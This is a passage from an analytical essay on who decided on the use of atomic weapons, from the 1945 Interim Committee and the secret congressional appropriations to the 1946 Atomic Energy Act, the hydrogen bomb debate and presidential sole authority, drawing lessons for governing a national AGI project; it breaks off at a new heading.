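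In early May Stimson assembled and chaired an Interim Committee to recommend how to use the bomb in the war and what policy to adopt afterward. Its members included Bush, Conant, the physicist Karl Compton, Under Secretary of the Navy Ralph Bard, Assistant Secretary of State William Clayton, and James Byrnes, who would soon be secretary of state. Marshall attended for the military. A Scientific Panel of four physicists advised the committee: Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence, and Karl Compton's brother Arthur. The committee could only advise, and its recommendations went to Truman through Stimson.

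The members spent most of their time on postwar questions, such as how long the American monopoly would last and what to tell the Soviet Union. On May 31 Lawrence suggested that a demonstration might persuade Japan to surrender. The group discussed the idea at lunch and rejected it because they thought the bomb might fail, the Japanese might shoot down the plane or move American prisoners into the area, and a demonstration would spoil the shock of the first attack. They agreed that the United States should instead bomb a war plant surrounded by workers' houses, as soon as possible and without warning. When Stimson took the recommendation to Truman on June 6, he also said he was uneasy about the bombing of whole cities, partly because it damaged America's reputation.

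Stimson's committee had less to decide than its membership suggests, because planners already assumed an attack on a city by the time it considered the matter. Groves's Target Committee had been meeting for more than a month by then, and on May 10 and 11 it had discussed large urban areas more than three miles across. Stimson's committee chose a plant surrounded by homes as the target, which the historian Barton Bernstein, whom Burr cites, regards as an uneasy endorsement of terror bombing.

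### Bard, Franck and Szilard

The first organized objection came from the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, where scientists had worked out how to make plutonium. Arthur Compton, its director, told his staff about the Interim Committee's findings on June 2. Within days a group under James Franck, a Nobel laureate, had written the Franck Report. Leo Szilard, a physicist who had helped persuade Roosevelt to fund the research, was a main contributor. The group opposed a surprise attack on Japan and proposed a demonstration in a desert or on a barren island. They argued that an unannounced attack would start an arms race and make it much harder to win support for international control of atomic energy, which they saw as the only way to prevent such a race.

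Compton sent the Franck Report to Stimson on June 12 with a note describing his doubts about it. He also sat on the Scientific Panel and helped write its June 16 answer to the report. The panel concluded that no technical demonstration was likely to make Japan surrender and recommended early military use, though it wanted the government to inform its allies first. The Interim Committee sided with the panel on June 21.

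Bard had sat on the committee that recommended an attack without warning, and on June 27 he dissented in a memo. He wanted Japan to receive a preliminary warning, for the sake of the United States' position as a "great humanitarian nation". Stimson received the memo the next day, but the plan did not change. The historian Gar Alperovitz cites evidence that Bard then took his case to Truman, who said he had already examined the question thoroughly. Bernstein notes that Bard later denied any such meeting, and the White House appointment logs support the denial.

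Szilard made a last attempt with a petition to the president, dated July 17. About 68 project scientists signed it, mostly physicists and biologists. They asked Truman to make the surrender terms public in detail and raised the danger of an arms race, but they didn't rule out military use. Truman had already left for the Allied leaders' conference at Potsdam, outside Berlin, and never saw the petition.

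Groves had little patience with the scientists' objections. He had kept Szilard under surveillance, and he told Freed that the Chicago scientists had objected only after Germany's defeat, when they had time for "academic discussions". His point about timing is partly fair, because many of them had joined to stop Hitler. But the project's purpose had changed while they worked on it, and this was their first chance to respond.

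### Kyoto

In late May, Groves's committee put Kyoto, Hiroshima, Niigata and the arsenal at Kokura at the top of its target list. Groves preferred Kyoto because it was large enough to show the full extent of the damage. He planned to take the list to Marshall, but Stimson asked about it first and insisted on seeing it at once. When Groves protested that Marshall should approve it first, Stimson replied that on this matter he was "the kingpin". Stimson refused to allow an attack on Kyoto, the former capital and a center of Japanese culture.

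Groves kept asking Stimson to approve Kyoto as a target. He thought he had raised it between six and twelve times before the Potsdam conference, and he then tried again by cable. On July 24 Stimson took the question to Truman. Stimson argued that destroying the city would leave such bitterness that the Japanese might side with the Soviet Union after the war, and Truman agreed emphatically. Nagasaki took Kyoto's place in the order issued the next day.

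This was the clearest case of an official ruling out a target for non-military reasons. Stimson could do it because he was Groves's civilian superior, cared about the subject and happened to ask in time. No rule protected cultural sites, and the exemption covered only one city. Stimson had doubts about the general policy of attacking cities but left it in place.

Truman may have misunderstood what he had agreed to. He wrote in his diary for July 25 that he had told Stimson to aim at soldiers and sailors and "not women and children", and that the target would be purely military. Historians including Bernstein have suggested that he either failed to grasp the bomb's power or was deceiving himself. Wellerstein's *The Most Awful Responsibility* argues that the diary records an honest mistake. His summary of the book for the Next Big Idea Club, *What You May Not Know About Truman*, proposes that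 Truman thought the discussion of Kyoto was about choosing between a city and a military base, and only learned on August 8 that Hiroshima was a city full of civilians. If Wellerstein is right, the one target decision Truman made before the bombings was based on a mistake about the alternative to Kyoto.

### The order to attack and the order to stop

Truman signed no order to drop the bomb. Prologue, the magazine of the US National Archives, explains that his handwritten note from Potsdam approving a "release" referred to a public statement, though people sometimes cite it as the order. The attack order was the War Department's *Memo for General Carl Spaatz*, dated July 25, 1945. Groves drafted it, and Stimson and Marshall issued it. It told the air force to drop the first bomb on one of four cities as soon as the weather allowed visual bombing after about August 3. More bombs were to follow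 on the same targets "as soon as made ready by the project staff". The president did not have to approve each attack, and the timing depended on bomb production and the weather.

Historians disagree about how much of a decision Truman made. Alperovitz and Martin Sherwin think he made a real one, by choosing the bomb over diplomacy. Bernstein finds that Truman never questioned the assumption that the country would use it. Groves held that authority belonged to the president, but in his memoir he described Truman's decision as "one of noninterference". The documents support Groves's description. Truman knew the operation was coming and could have stopped it, but nobody gave him a plain choice between using the bomb and not using it.

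Even the choice of which city to bomb could fall to a pilot. On August 9, Charles Sweeney made three passes over Kokura, his primary target, but met bad visibility and anti-aircraft fire and decided to fly on to Nagasaki. The bomb killed about 40,000 people there immediately. Wellerstein believes Truman had no warning of this second attack, because a telegram Truman saw on July 24 gave dates only for the plutonium bombs and so suggested that just one bomb would be ready in early August. However, Gosling writes that Stimson briefed Truman on both the uranium bomb and the plutonium bomb that same day. Truman had probably been told about both bombs, but he may not have realized that two cities would be hit three days apart.

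On August 10 Groves (1945) told Marshall that the next bomb was ahead of schedule. The last components would leave New Mexico on August 12 or 13, and the bomb would be ready for the first good weather after August 17 or 18. Marshall wrote on the memo, "It is not to be released over Japan without express authority from the President." That afternoon Truman told his cabinet that he had given orders to stop the atomic bombing. Wallace, now secretary of commerce, wrote in his diary that Truman did so because he found the thought of killing another 100,000 people too horrible and didn't like the idea of killing "all those kids".

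*Groves to Marshall on third atomic bomb (with reply)* (Wellerstein, 2018) treats the memo as evidence that Truman was asserting personal control over nuclear use. The July 25 order had allowed the next bomb to be dropped unless the president intervened, but the August 10 order required his approval first.

The new rule covered dropping the bomb but not shipping it. The George C. Marshall Foundation's *Not to Be Released ... Without Express Authority from the President* (2023) recounts, from Groves's records, that Groves and Marshall had agreed to hold the plutonium shipment until noon on August 13 to give Japan time to surrender. By noon no word had come from Tokyo, and Groves could not reach Stimson or Marshall. He and Marshall's deputy, Thomas Handy, agreed that they had no authority to delay any longer. Groves held back the plutonium anyway and asked Handy to tell Marshall that Groves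 was exceeding his instructions. Japan surrendered the next day. Wellerstein doubts that Groves deserves much credit for the halt, because he had been working to get the bomb ready as fast as he could.

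## How much did Congress know about the bomb?

Congress took no part in these decisions, but it paid for the work. The government spent about $2 billion on the bomb, and neither chamber openly debated the project during the war. Aschenbrenner's footnote claims that Congress did not know about the Manhattan Project, which is true of nearly all of its 531 members. But officials told seven of its leaders about the bomb in 1944, and some members of the House Appropriations Committee knew that a huge secret project existed long before they knew much else about it.

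### Spending without a new vote

None of the early steps to fund and organize atomic research required Congress to vote on it. According to Gosling, the government's first spending on uranium research was $6,000 in February 1940. The committee in charge depended on the military for funds. That June Roosevelt moved the work to a new National Defense Research Committee under Bush, which drew on the president's emergency fund, according to the encyclopedia article *Office of Scientific Research and Development*. A year later he created a larger research office under Bush by executive order and, as OSTI notes, placed it inside the Executive Office of the President. When Bush described the prospects for a bomb in October 1941, Roosevelt indicated that he would find the money, according to the National Constitution Center's *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project* (2018).

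Factories cost far more than research, so the project turned to the Army's construction money. Bush's December *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs* (1942), which asked for $315 million, put the likely total at about $400 million, with many unknowns. The project had so far received $85 million from construction funds under the Chief of Engineers, who headed the Army Corps of Engineers. Bush suggested two ways to keep going until Congress supplied more. Roosevelt could use funds under his own control, or he could let the Chief of Engineers sign contracts for more money than the Chief had and repay the difference later. The second method would commit the government to spending money that Congress had not yet granted.

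Some of the money for the bomb may have come from a reserve that Congress had intended for ordinary military construction. In an interview published by Voices of the Manhattan Project, Groves told Groueff that the last time he testified on construction, a committee asked whether its appropriation was large enough. He said he would rather have a big reserve. The chairman offered him another billion dollars because the committee could trust him not to spend it unless he had to. The committee's members had never heard of the bomb. Groves thought that much of the surplus later reached the project indirectly, though he admitted that he didn't know.

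The other main source of money was "Expediting Production", an appropriation for speeding up the supply of military equipment. Under Secretary of War Robert Patterson controlled it. As an example of such concealment, Groves told Groueff that a bill might provide $55 million for some purpose, with an understanding that $5 million would go elsewhere.

### Senator Truman's committee

In 1943 Harry Truman, then a senator from Missouri, chaired a committee that investigated waste and profiteering in war production. He came across a suspicious plant at Pasco, Washington, part of the Hanford works that would make plutonium, and asked its managers to testify. On June 17 Secretary of War Stimson telephoned him and said the plant was "part of a very important secret development". According to HISTORY.com's *FDR’s secretary of war stifles Truman’s inquiry into suspicious defense plant* (2009), Truman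 interrupted to say that if the plant had a specific purpose and Stimson thought it was all right, "that's all I need to know". Stimson added that the purpose was unique as well as secret.

Truman did not ask for a confidential explanation, or for any way to check later that the money was going where Stimson said. But his committee remained interested after the call. Late in 1943, a Washington Post columnist wrote that it was about to investigate a half-billion-dollar War Department project in Washington State. The Office of Censorship, which had asked editors in June to print nothing about atomic energy, had the article withdrawn before many people saw it. Although the censorship was voluntary, it made members of Congress unlikely to learn from newspapers what officials would not tell them.

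Patterson later recalled that the committee had once decided to visit Pasco and that the War Department had refused. The most powerful investigating committee in the wartime Senate failed to get inside the plant, partly because of that refusal and partly because its chairman deferred to Stimson.

### The two briefings of 1944

Groves let each person on the project learn only what his own job required, a rule he called compartmentalization, and he applied it to Congress too. The National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project* quotes him as saying that nobody was to have access "solely by virtue of his commission or official position". The rule held while the project could be funded with money that Congress had already set aside for the War Department. By early 1944 the project's leaders expected to need at least $600 million for the fiscal year beginning in July,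 and they could no longer take that much from the Army's engineering budget without telling someone in Congress. They consulted Roosevelt, who directed Stimson, Bush and Marshall to brief the leaders of both parties.

On February 18 Stimson, Bush and Marshall went to the office of the Speaker of the House, Sam Rayburn. The majority leader, John McCormack, and the minority leader, Joseph Martin, joined them. Stimson described the project's history, its cost so far and what it would take to finish. Bush explained the science and the likely destructive power of the weapon, and Marshall discussed how atomic bombs might fit into Allied strategy. The congressmen pledged unreserved support and promised to find a way to handle the money in committee without disclosing its purpose. Bush found the meeting "most reassuring".

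Stimson and Bush did not brief the senators until June. The four senators were the majority leader, Alben Barkley; the minority leader, Wallace White; and the chairman and senior Republican of the military appropriations subcommittee, Elmer Thomas and Styles Bridges. Marshall was out of town, so General George Richards, the War Department's budget officer, took his place. Stimson recalled that the senators were very much impressed and promised to help, keep absolute silence and prevent public discussion.

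Catie Edmondson, a New York Times reporter who investigated the appropriation, describes the senators' meeting in Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*. One senator got his invitation by telephone an hour beforehand and was instructed not to tell even his staff where he was going. Thomas wrote in his memoir that he had never heard the word "fission" before, and Rayburn had never heard of Bush. These men were deciding whether to support one of the most expensive projects of the war, and everything they knew about it came from the officials who wanted the money.

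The leaders hid the appropriation and discouraged questions about it, as the officials wanted. According to Edmondson, Congress approved $800 million in 1944, more than the $600 million minimum in the earlier estimate. The money was listed under "Expediting Production", a heading the committee justified in its report with a paragraph about modern equipment for the armed forces. Edmondson searched the record of both chambers' floor debates and found no real argument about the bill's contents. One senator objected to a provision he considered unrelated to military spending, but that provision had nothing to do with the bomb.

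Rayburn also told a historian that he once saw one of the congressmen who knew the secret talking to a reporter and looking guilty. Rayburn took the reporter aside and said that a good American would not write about it, and the reporter didn't. The journalist Tim Weiner, whose book *Blank Check* Edmondson cites, regards the 1944 item as the beginning of the "black budget", the secret spending that later governments hid under vague headings.

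### Confidence or money

Stimson and Groves gave different reasons for telling the leaders. Stimson presented it as a matter of confidence between the executive branch and Congress. Groves said the project could not have got the money otherwise. Edmondson found a similar contrast in the records she read. In the meetings, officials spoke of Congress as an equal branch that they naturally had to include, but in private their attitude was more that they needed money and supposed they had to tell somebody.

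The timing supports Groves's account. Bush told his superiors in December 1942 that the project would need hundreds of millions of dollars from Congress, but officials didn't brief a single congressional leader for another 14 months. Stimson had a good opportunity to take a senator into his confidence when Truman inquired in June 1943, but he used the call to end the conversation. The difference by February 1944 was the project's higher cost.

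Stimson may still have meant what he said. He told the leaders of both parties, though a few friendly Democrats might have been enough, and he brought the scientist who could best explain the weapon. But he confided only in the members of Congress whose help he needed, and only when he needed it. Groves was blunter about his own attitude. He told Groueff that understanding how Washington worked had let him "handle the congressional committees to the extent that I had to".

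### Engel and the visit to Oak Ridge

The 1944 arrangement kept most members quiet, but not all. By early 1945 the project employed about 120,000 people, and some of them wrote to their representatives. Stories spread about waste and expensive housing. Albert Engel, a Michigan Republican on the House Appropriations Committee, was especially hard to put off. He inspected military sites at his own expense, and he grew suspicious of the Clinton works at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, because the Army would not let him in. Patterson had talked him out of a visit about a year earlier.

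On February 24, 1945, Patterson and Groves went to the office of John Taber, another Republican on the committee, to meet Taber, Engel and a third member, Richard Wigglesworth. Patterson described the meeting in the War Department's *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (1945), which he sent to Stimson the next day. Engel had written to Stimson about the project, and Patterson told him it was indiscreet to dictate such a letter to a stenographer. He also told the three congressmen that this was the department's most secret and most important project, that Bush and others of the highest ability supported it, and that he himself did not know its nature.

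Engel replied that he had a duty to find out what the department was spending public money on. He said he had gone as far as he could and would demand an investigation unless he learned more. Much of the talk was about land, roads and housing. Taber and Wigglesworth, whom Patterson called most friendly, suggested showing Engel a rough breakdown of those costs. Patterson needed Stimson's decision by Tuesday night because the House would debate the money on Wednesday. He recommended the breakdown, which he thought would satisfy Engel "for the time being". He also proposed sending two senators and two representatives, all exceptionally discreet, to see the main plants.

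According to the National Counterintelligence Center, Stimson and Taber then persuaded Engel not to object on the House floor, but only by promising him a visit to some of the project's installations. On April 10 Stimson and Groves went to Oak Ridge, Tennessee, to prepare for what the officials called "future trouble with Congressmen". Roosevelt had approved the congressmen's tour, but he died two days later. Truman, who as a senator had agreed not to look into the Pasco plant, had to approve the tour again.

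In May five members of the House Appropriations Committee spent two days at Oak Ridge with Groves and the officer who ran the Manhattan District. Rayburn had helped choose the five: chairman Clarence Cannon, George Mahon, Buell Snyder, Taber and Engel. They came back convinced that the government had spent the money well and ready to support the next budget. Groves later wrote that they were impressed enough to ask whether the site needed more, though Edmondson warns that some of Groves's claims should be treated with caution. No group of senators inspected the plants until after Japan's surrender.

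Engel got further than Truman had because he sat on a committee whose approval the department needed that week. His threat to speak on the floor gave him more leverage than Truman's power to hold hearings, since a public argument over the appropriation would itself have exposed the secret. But Engel's concern was wasteful spending, and the tour resolved it.

### What the appropriations committees heard

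Patterson's memo also suggests that Congress was not completely ignorant of the bomb when it voted the money, contrary to the common story. He wrote that when the department asked for new appropriations, officials had "mentioned the project in a general way" to the House subcommittee on military appropriations and explained that the project made the large sums for the Corps of Engineers and for "Expediting Production" necessary. Both he and Marshall had testified on the subject in closed sessions, off the record.

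He gave more detail about a session held two weeks before the memo. The department was short of "Expediting Production" money and wanted to transfer funds from other accounts, so it asked permission from another House subcommittee, which handled additional spending requests during the year. Patterson and Richards told its members that the project was most secret, that the president had directed it and that it was most important to winning the war. When asked, they said it had cost $1.2 billion so far. They declined to answer several other questions, and the subcommittee did not object.

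Staff of the Senate Appropriations Committee later said that nobody had ever mentioned the bomb to their committee. Their account and Patterson's can both be true. Patterson was writing about the House, and he referred only to "the project", which a member could learn was secret, urgent and very expensive without hearing that it would produce a bomb. A man who told three congressmen that he did not know the nature of the work is unlikely to have explained it to a subcommittee. Marshall did know, and may have told the House members more in his own testimony, but Patterson described what they heard as general, which suggests that Marshall did not.

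The secrecy also explains why the Senate staff would have known nothing even if some senators did. Officials told one senator they briefed not to tell even his staff where he was going, and off-the-record testimony left no transcript for staff to find. Thomas and Bridges, who both sat on the Senate committee, had heard about the bomb in June 1944. The staff's statement is therefore probably true of the committee as a body but not of every senator on it.

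Patterson's evidence is the best available on the House side because he wrote at the time, in private, to a superior who knew the facts and would have noticed an exaggeration. Years later, Groves recalled that the committees did not ask why the department was moving money around, because the leaders told them, "This is all right, don't ask any questions." But the War Department memo shows that members did ask and that officials refused to answer.

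### Consent to the spending

Legally, Congress appropriated the money, but most members voted for a budget heading without knowing what the money was really for. At most a few dozen knew that some of it went to a secret project. The seven leaders gave fuller consent, because Stimson and Bush had told them that the money was for an atomic bomb.

The officials asked the congressional leaders only for money and secrecy. Nobody asked them whether the United States should use the bomb, against which country or after what warning, or who should control it after the war. The leaders could have refused the money, but that would have meant halting wartime work on a weapon that Germany might also be building. Their promise of secrecy kept them from consulting colleagues, staff or independent scientists before they answered, and officials were not required to consult them again if the project's purpose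 changed. The leaders had no vote when the bomb became a weapon for use against Japan.

The same limit applied to the five congressmen who visited Oak Ridge. They were there to judge whether the Army had wasted money on roads and housing. That month, Groves's Target Committee was comparing Japanese cities as possible targets, and by early June the Interim Committee, which had no sitting member of Congress, had recommended an attack without warning.

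## Did civilian control after 1945 change who decides?

After Japan surrendered, Congress could debate atomic energy openly for the first time. Within a year it had transferred the work from the Army to a civilian commission and given a committee of its own members a legal right to know what the commission was doing. More people therefore took part in decisions about building weapons, but the new law did not specify who could order an attack.

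### Two bills

The War Department drafted the first bill, which Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced in October 1945. The May-Johnson bill would have put atomic energy under a commission of nine part-time members, with an administrator to run the daily work. Serving officers were eligible for these posts, so a general like Groves might have stayed in charge under what supporters could call civilian control.

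Many scientists in Chicago and at Oak Ridge thought the bill would keep research under military control, which they had tolerated only because of the war. They particularly disliked its penalties for security violations, which Gosling gives as ten years in prison and a $100,000 fine. Three of the four physicists on the wartime Scientific Panel, Lawrence, Fermi and Oppenheimer, were more willing to accept the bill, though Oppenheimer had some misgivings. Some of Truman's advisers objected instead that a part-time commission would be too independent of the president. While scientists campaigned against the bill in Washington, Senator Arthur Vandenberg, a Michigan Republican, delayed it with a parliamentary maneuver. Truman withdrew his support late in 1945.

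Brien McMahon, a first-year Democratic senator from Connecticut, had meanwhile persuaded the Senate to create a special committee on atomic energy, which he chaired. On December 20 he introduced a substitute bill that scientists had helped him write. It provided for full-time civilian commissioners, gave them custody of the weapons and encouraged open research. Groves opposed it. According to Gosling, he thought its security provisions were weak and the military's role too small, and he expected part-time posts to attract more eminent people.

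McMahon's bill passed only after senators gave the military some of what it wanted. Groves persuaded Vandenberg to propose a committee through which the armed services could advise the commission and object to its decisions. The House went further and voted to put a military representative on the commission itself, but the Senate refused, and Time reported that the House backed down when the two chambers negotiated.

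The scientists did less well on secrecy. The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* explains that late changes to the bill added heavy punishments for passing on atomic secrets. The final law allowed up to 20 years in prison for disclosing secrets to help a foreign country, and death if the offender also meant to injure the United States. The bill the scientists had defeated set a maximum of ten years, although its fines were larger.

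### What the Act created

Truman signed the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* on August 1. It created an Atomic Energy Commission of five members, whom the president appointed with the Senate's consent. After the first two years, they would serve staggered five-year terms, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The president would also appoint nine civilians to a General Advisory Committee to advise the commission on science. If the military's liaison committee objected to something the commission did, the secretary of war or the secretary of the navy could take the dispute to the president, whose decision was final.

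Congress created a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine members from each chamber and no more than five of each nine from the same party. The commission had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", which gave 18 members a continuing right to information, whereas in 1944 officials who needed money had briefed seven congressional leaders. The committee could also hire experts and compel witnesses to testify, and it received every bill that mainly concerned atomic energy.

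The commission owned all fissionable material (the enriched uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction) and nearly all the plants that could make it in quantity. Private owners had to give up any they held, for compensation. Companies could operate the plants under contract, as Union Carbide did at Oak Ridge, but they had to accept frequent inspections and follow the commission's safety and security rules.

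The Act also created "restricted data", which covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material for power. This information was secret from the moment it existed, even if a private scientist had just thought of it, whereas ordinary secrecy begins only when an official classifies a document. It stayed secret until the commission decided that it was safe to publish.

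Congress also set goals for atomic energy. The commission was to promote public welfare, a higher standard of living, free competition and world peace, subject to "the paramount objective of assuring the common defense and security". Defense therefore came first if the goals conflicted, but the Act didn't define what defense required. Before the commission could license a peaceful use, it had to send a report to Congress through the president and wait 90 days while Congress was in session. New weapons had no such waiting period, but the commission could develop and produce them only with the president's express consent and direction, which it had to obtain at least once a year.

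### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on August 29, 1949. American aircraft picked up radioactive debris within days, and on September 19 a panel of scientists agreed that it had come from a bomb. The law required the commission to keep the joint committee "fully and currently informed," and the commission wanted to share the news, but Truman held it back. He told McMahon, by then the joint committee's chairman, on September 22. The other members learned the next morning, shortly before the public did. The president could evidently delay a disclosure that the law required. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Research*, part of the official history *Atomic Shield*, records that the committee was also still asking for information on the size of the weapons stockpile.

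Within two weeks Lewis Strauss, one of the five commissioners, proposed a "quantum jump" in weapons. He meant the hydrogen bomb, which people in the program called the Super. It would use an atomic explosion to fuse light atoms, and its power had no theoretical limit. Strauss doubted that his colleagues would support him, so he also spoke to Sidney Souers, the executive secretary of the National Security Council (NSC), which advised the president on foreign and military policy. Souers found that Truman seemed to know nothing about the weapon, although scientists at Los Alamos had been studying it for years.

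The physicists Edward Teller, Ernest Lawrence and Luis Alvarez were already promoting the Super. Lawrence and Alvarez had lunch with McMahon on October 10 and found him enthusiastic. David Lilienthal, the commission's chairman, disliked the idea and asked the General Advisory Committee, which Oppenheimer chaired, for its opinion. Eight of its nine members met from October 28 to 30.

All eight opposed an all-out effort to build the Super. They gave technical reasons, including that the bomb might need large amounts of tritium, a rare form of hydrogen. But they thought a concerted program had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years, so feasibility wasn't their only concern. Six members, including Oppenheimer and Conant, called it a potential "weapon of genocide" and wanted the United States to renounce it unconditionally. Fermi and Isidor Rabi called it "necessarily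 an evil thing considered in any light", but proposed asking other countries to join a pledge not to build it. The absent member, Glenn Seaborg, had written to Oppenheimer that he would need good arguments before he could recommend against the weapon. It is unclear whether Oppenheimer discussed the letter with the others.

McMahon later told his committee that the scientists had gone far beyond their competence by raising moral and political objections. The official history partly supports this view, finding that the scientists lost their protection as technical advisers and exposed themselves to political attack. But the commission had asked them two questions that physics alone couldn't answer: whether the country would use such a weapon if it had one, and what its military worth would be.

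The commission split three to two. In its report to Truman on November 9, Lilienthal, Sumner Pike and Henry Smyth recommended against developing the Super at that time. Strauss and Gordon Dean wanted to approach the Soviet Union secretly about international control and develop the weapon if that failed. The commissioners attached the advisory committee's report, so the scientists' dissent reached the president, which Szilard's petition had not done in 1945. But the majority could not stop the project, and all five commissioners agreed that the decision was Truman's.

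McMahon worked hard to reverse the recommendation. He told Teller that the advisory committee's report made him sick, then toured the laboratories and plants in the West and met Strauss in Los Angeles. On November 21 he sent Truman a letter of about 5,000 words, arguing that there was no moral difference between one large explosion and many smaller ones that did the same damage, and that disaster was almost certain if the Soviet Union got the weapon first. In January he read the letter to the joint committee, and most members approved. The committee heard from General Omar Bradley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, on January 20, and from the commissioners a week later. By the end of the month it was drafting a recommendation to build the Super, although two Republican senators thought it should wait until the president asked for one.

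Meanwhile, on November 18, Truman had asked Secretary of State Dean Acheson, Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson and Lilienthal to advise him as a special committee of the NSC. Lilienthal, who had already submitted his resignation, was now one of three advisers. The special committee's staff asked the military what the Super was for and got little in reply. The Joint Chiefs wrote a rebuttal of the advisory committee's views, but when Lilienthal asked to show it to the scientists, Truman's staff told him it was confidential advice to the president. He could share it only with the other commissioners.

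The special committee met on the morning of January 31, 1950. Acheson brought a recommendation to find out whether the Super would work and to put off any decision on producing it in quantity. Johnson had the second part removed. Lilienthal asked them to examine first whether the country should rely so heavily on weapons of mass destruction. Acheson agreed with much of what he said but thought that pressure from Congress made delay impossible. They reached Truman's office at about 12:35 and left before 12:45. Truman told them he thought the United States should never use such weapons, but that Soviet behavior forced it to make them.

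Truman cut Lilienthal short, saying that a quiet review would have been possible if Senator Edwin Johnson hadn't spoken out. Johnson, who had sponsored the War Department's bill in 1945, had mentioned the Super on television on November 1. Truman had responded by ordering McMahon and the attorney general to stop leaks. The subject became front-page news only in mid-January, which left the public about two weeks to discuss it.

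The advisory committee, the commission, the joint committee and Truman's special committee had places for 34 people, counting Lilienthal once. Military leaders, staff and a few dozen scientists also took part. This group was much wider than the one that planned the attacks on Japan, and it included elected members of both parties who knew what they were discussing. Yet the elected members pushed for the Super, while most of the commissioners and scientists wanted restraint. Civilian control allowed a serious argument about whether to build the weapon, but did not make either answer more likely.

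It is hard to say how much the lobbying mattered. The Joint Chiefs had told Truman that it would be intolerable for the Soviets to have the Super if the United States did not, and that alone might have persuaded him. Acheson and Johnson cited Congress mainly as a reason not to wait. McMahon and his colleagues probably did more to shorten the debate than to change its result.

Acheson's draft also called for a review of national strategy. He left the chairman of the civilian commission out of that review, partly because the commission had to keep the joint committee informed. Congress had won the right to that information in 1946.

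### How the president came to decide alone

Sole authority is the president's power to order the use of nuclear weapons without anyone else's consent. Others may advise but have no formal veto, though a president may delegate the power in advance. *Presidential unilateral nuclear use authority under Truman*, from The President and the Bomb, traces this arrangement to August 10, 1945, when Truman barred further atomic attacks without his express approval.

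The 1946 Act indirectly strengthened the president's position by letting him order the commission to hand bombs over to the military for whatever use he thought national defense required. This clause concerns custody, meaning who physically holds the weapons, though people often cite it as the legal basis for sole authority. In practice, custody and authority overlapped for several years because the military couldn't drop bombs that the commission still held.

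Almost three years after Hiroshima, Truman's secretary of the army, Kenneth Royall, did not regard the president's authority over atomic attacks as settled. In May 1948 he asked the National Security Council to settle who could authorize one. He thought the Joint Chiefs might do so on their own initiative, or the government might reserve the decision for the president "or to some other agent of the Government". The State Department noted that the question had never officially come before it.

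The military also wanted the bombs. On July 21, during the Soviet blockade of Berlin, Secretary of Defense James Forrestal formally asked Truman to transfer the whole stockpile. He argued that divided control could cause fatal confusion in a surprise attack and that troops needed to handle a weapon before they used it. Lilienthal replied that this was a question of broad policy. The National Security Archive has published a first-person account of the commission's case, in which the speaker told Truman he should decide it "not as Commander of the Armed Forces alone but as Chief Magistrate".

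Truman said the bomb "isn't a military weapon" because it killed "women and children and unarmed people". Two days later he told his cabinet that he had refused Forrestal's request. *The Most Awful Responsibility* (Wellerstein, 2025) describes the meeting and takes Truman's words from Lilienthal's diary. Lilienthal was on the winning side and may have embellished his account, but Truman's refusal is not in doubt.

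The National Security Council answered Royall in September with a paper called NSC 30. It concluded that the military must be ready to use atomic weapons and should plan accordingly, but that the government shouldn't decide beforehand whether to use them. In a war, the decision would be made "by the Chief Executive when he considers such decision to be required", and Congress was given no part in it. NSC 30 opposed even a public discussion, on the grounds that it might lead the Soviet Union to doubt American resolve. If the American people were ever to decide the matter, the paper said, they should do so during an actual emergency.

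Truman tacitly approved this top-secret paper, which Wellerstein considers the first official document to establish sole authority. Congress did not vote on it. Britain's wartime veto had ended that January, when a new agreement replaced the one Roosevelt and Churchill had made at Quebec. In November 1950 the White House told reporters that "by law" only the president could authorize use of the bomb, but there was no such law.

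Later presidents gave up custody of the weapons but kept the decision for themselves. Truman never let the military hold more than nine complete weapons, which went to Guam beginning in 1951. Under his successor, Dwight Eisenhower, new bomb designs and fear of a surprise attack made separate storage impractical, and by January 1961 the armed forces held about 90 percent of a stockpile of more than 18,000 weapons. Eisenhower also authorized commanders in advance to use the weapons in certain emergencies. The Act had left transfers of custody to the president's judgment.

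Congress therefore passed laws that changed who built, owned and could know about the technology. Presidents and their advisers set the rule on its use, and a president could change that rule the same way. If Congress followed this precedent for a national AGI project, it could create a commission, put the models under government ownership and receive regular reports, but still leave the president to decide whose orders the system obeys.

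### Bills to limit sole authority

Several members of Congress have tried to limit the use of nuclear weapons by law. Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu, both Democrats, first introduced their bill in 2016, when Barack Obama was president, and the Council for Livable World's *Senator Markey and Rep. Lieu Introduce the Restricting First Use of* (2017) notes that they meant it to apply to every president. In a December 2024 letter released by Senator Markey's office (2024), they asked President Biden to order an end to unilateral first-strike authority before he left office, though a successor could have reversed such an order.

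The current version, the *Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025*, would forbid spending federal money on a nuclear first strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorized the strike. Markey also drafted the limit as an amendment to the defense bill for fiscal 2026. The Senate bill went to the Foreign Relations Committee in January 2025, and PolicySoup's *S. 192 (119th) Bill Overview* still lists it there. The bill will lapse in January 2027 if Congress hasn't passed it.

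The public seems to share some of the sponsors' unease. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Rebecca Gibbons (2026) cites polling that shows most Americans are uncomfortable with sole authority, and she points out that some other nuclear powers require more than one person to make the decision. On November 1, 2026, the conservative magazine The New American reported that more than 200 organizations were urging Congress to prevent Trump from launching a nuclear attack on Iran (Kyrylenko (2026), *Coalition Urges Congress to Stop Trump From Nuking Iran*). The appeal is not evidence that he planned one, but under present rules Congress would have no formal say if he did.

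Under the Markey-Lieu bill, the president could still order nuclear retaliation without Congress's approval if the secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs had first confirmed to the president that someone had attacked the United States or certain allies with nuclear weapons. The two officials would thus gain some power over whether a strike needed Congress's approval, but the president can dismiss either of them.

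## Who would decide under current US law?

Congress has not passed an AI equivalent of the Atomic Energy Act, so a national AGI project that began now would fall under general laws on defense production, contracts, secrecy and presidential power. Those laws limit how the government can take control of a company much more than they limit what officials can do with a system once they have it. A president who tried to seize OpenAI without authorization from Congress would probably lose in court, but after lawfully obtaining a model, the president could decide what its specification said without asking anyone outside the executive branch.

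### Taking control of a model

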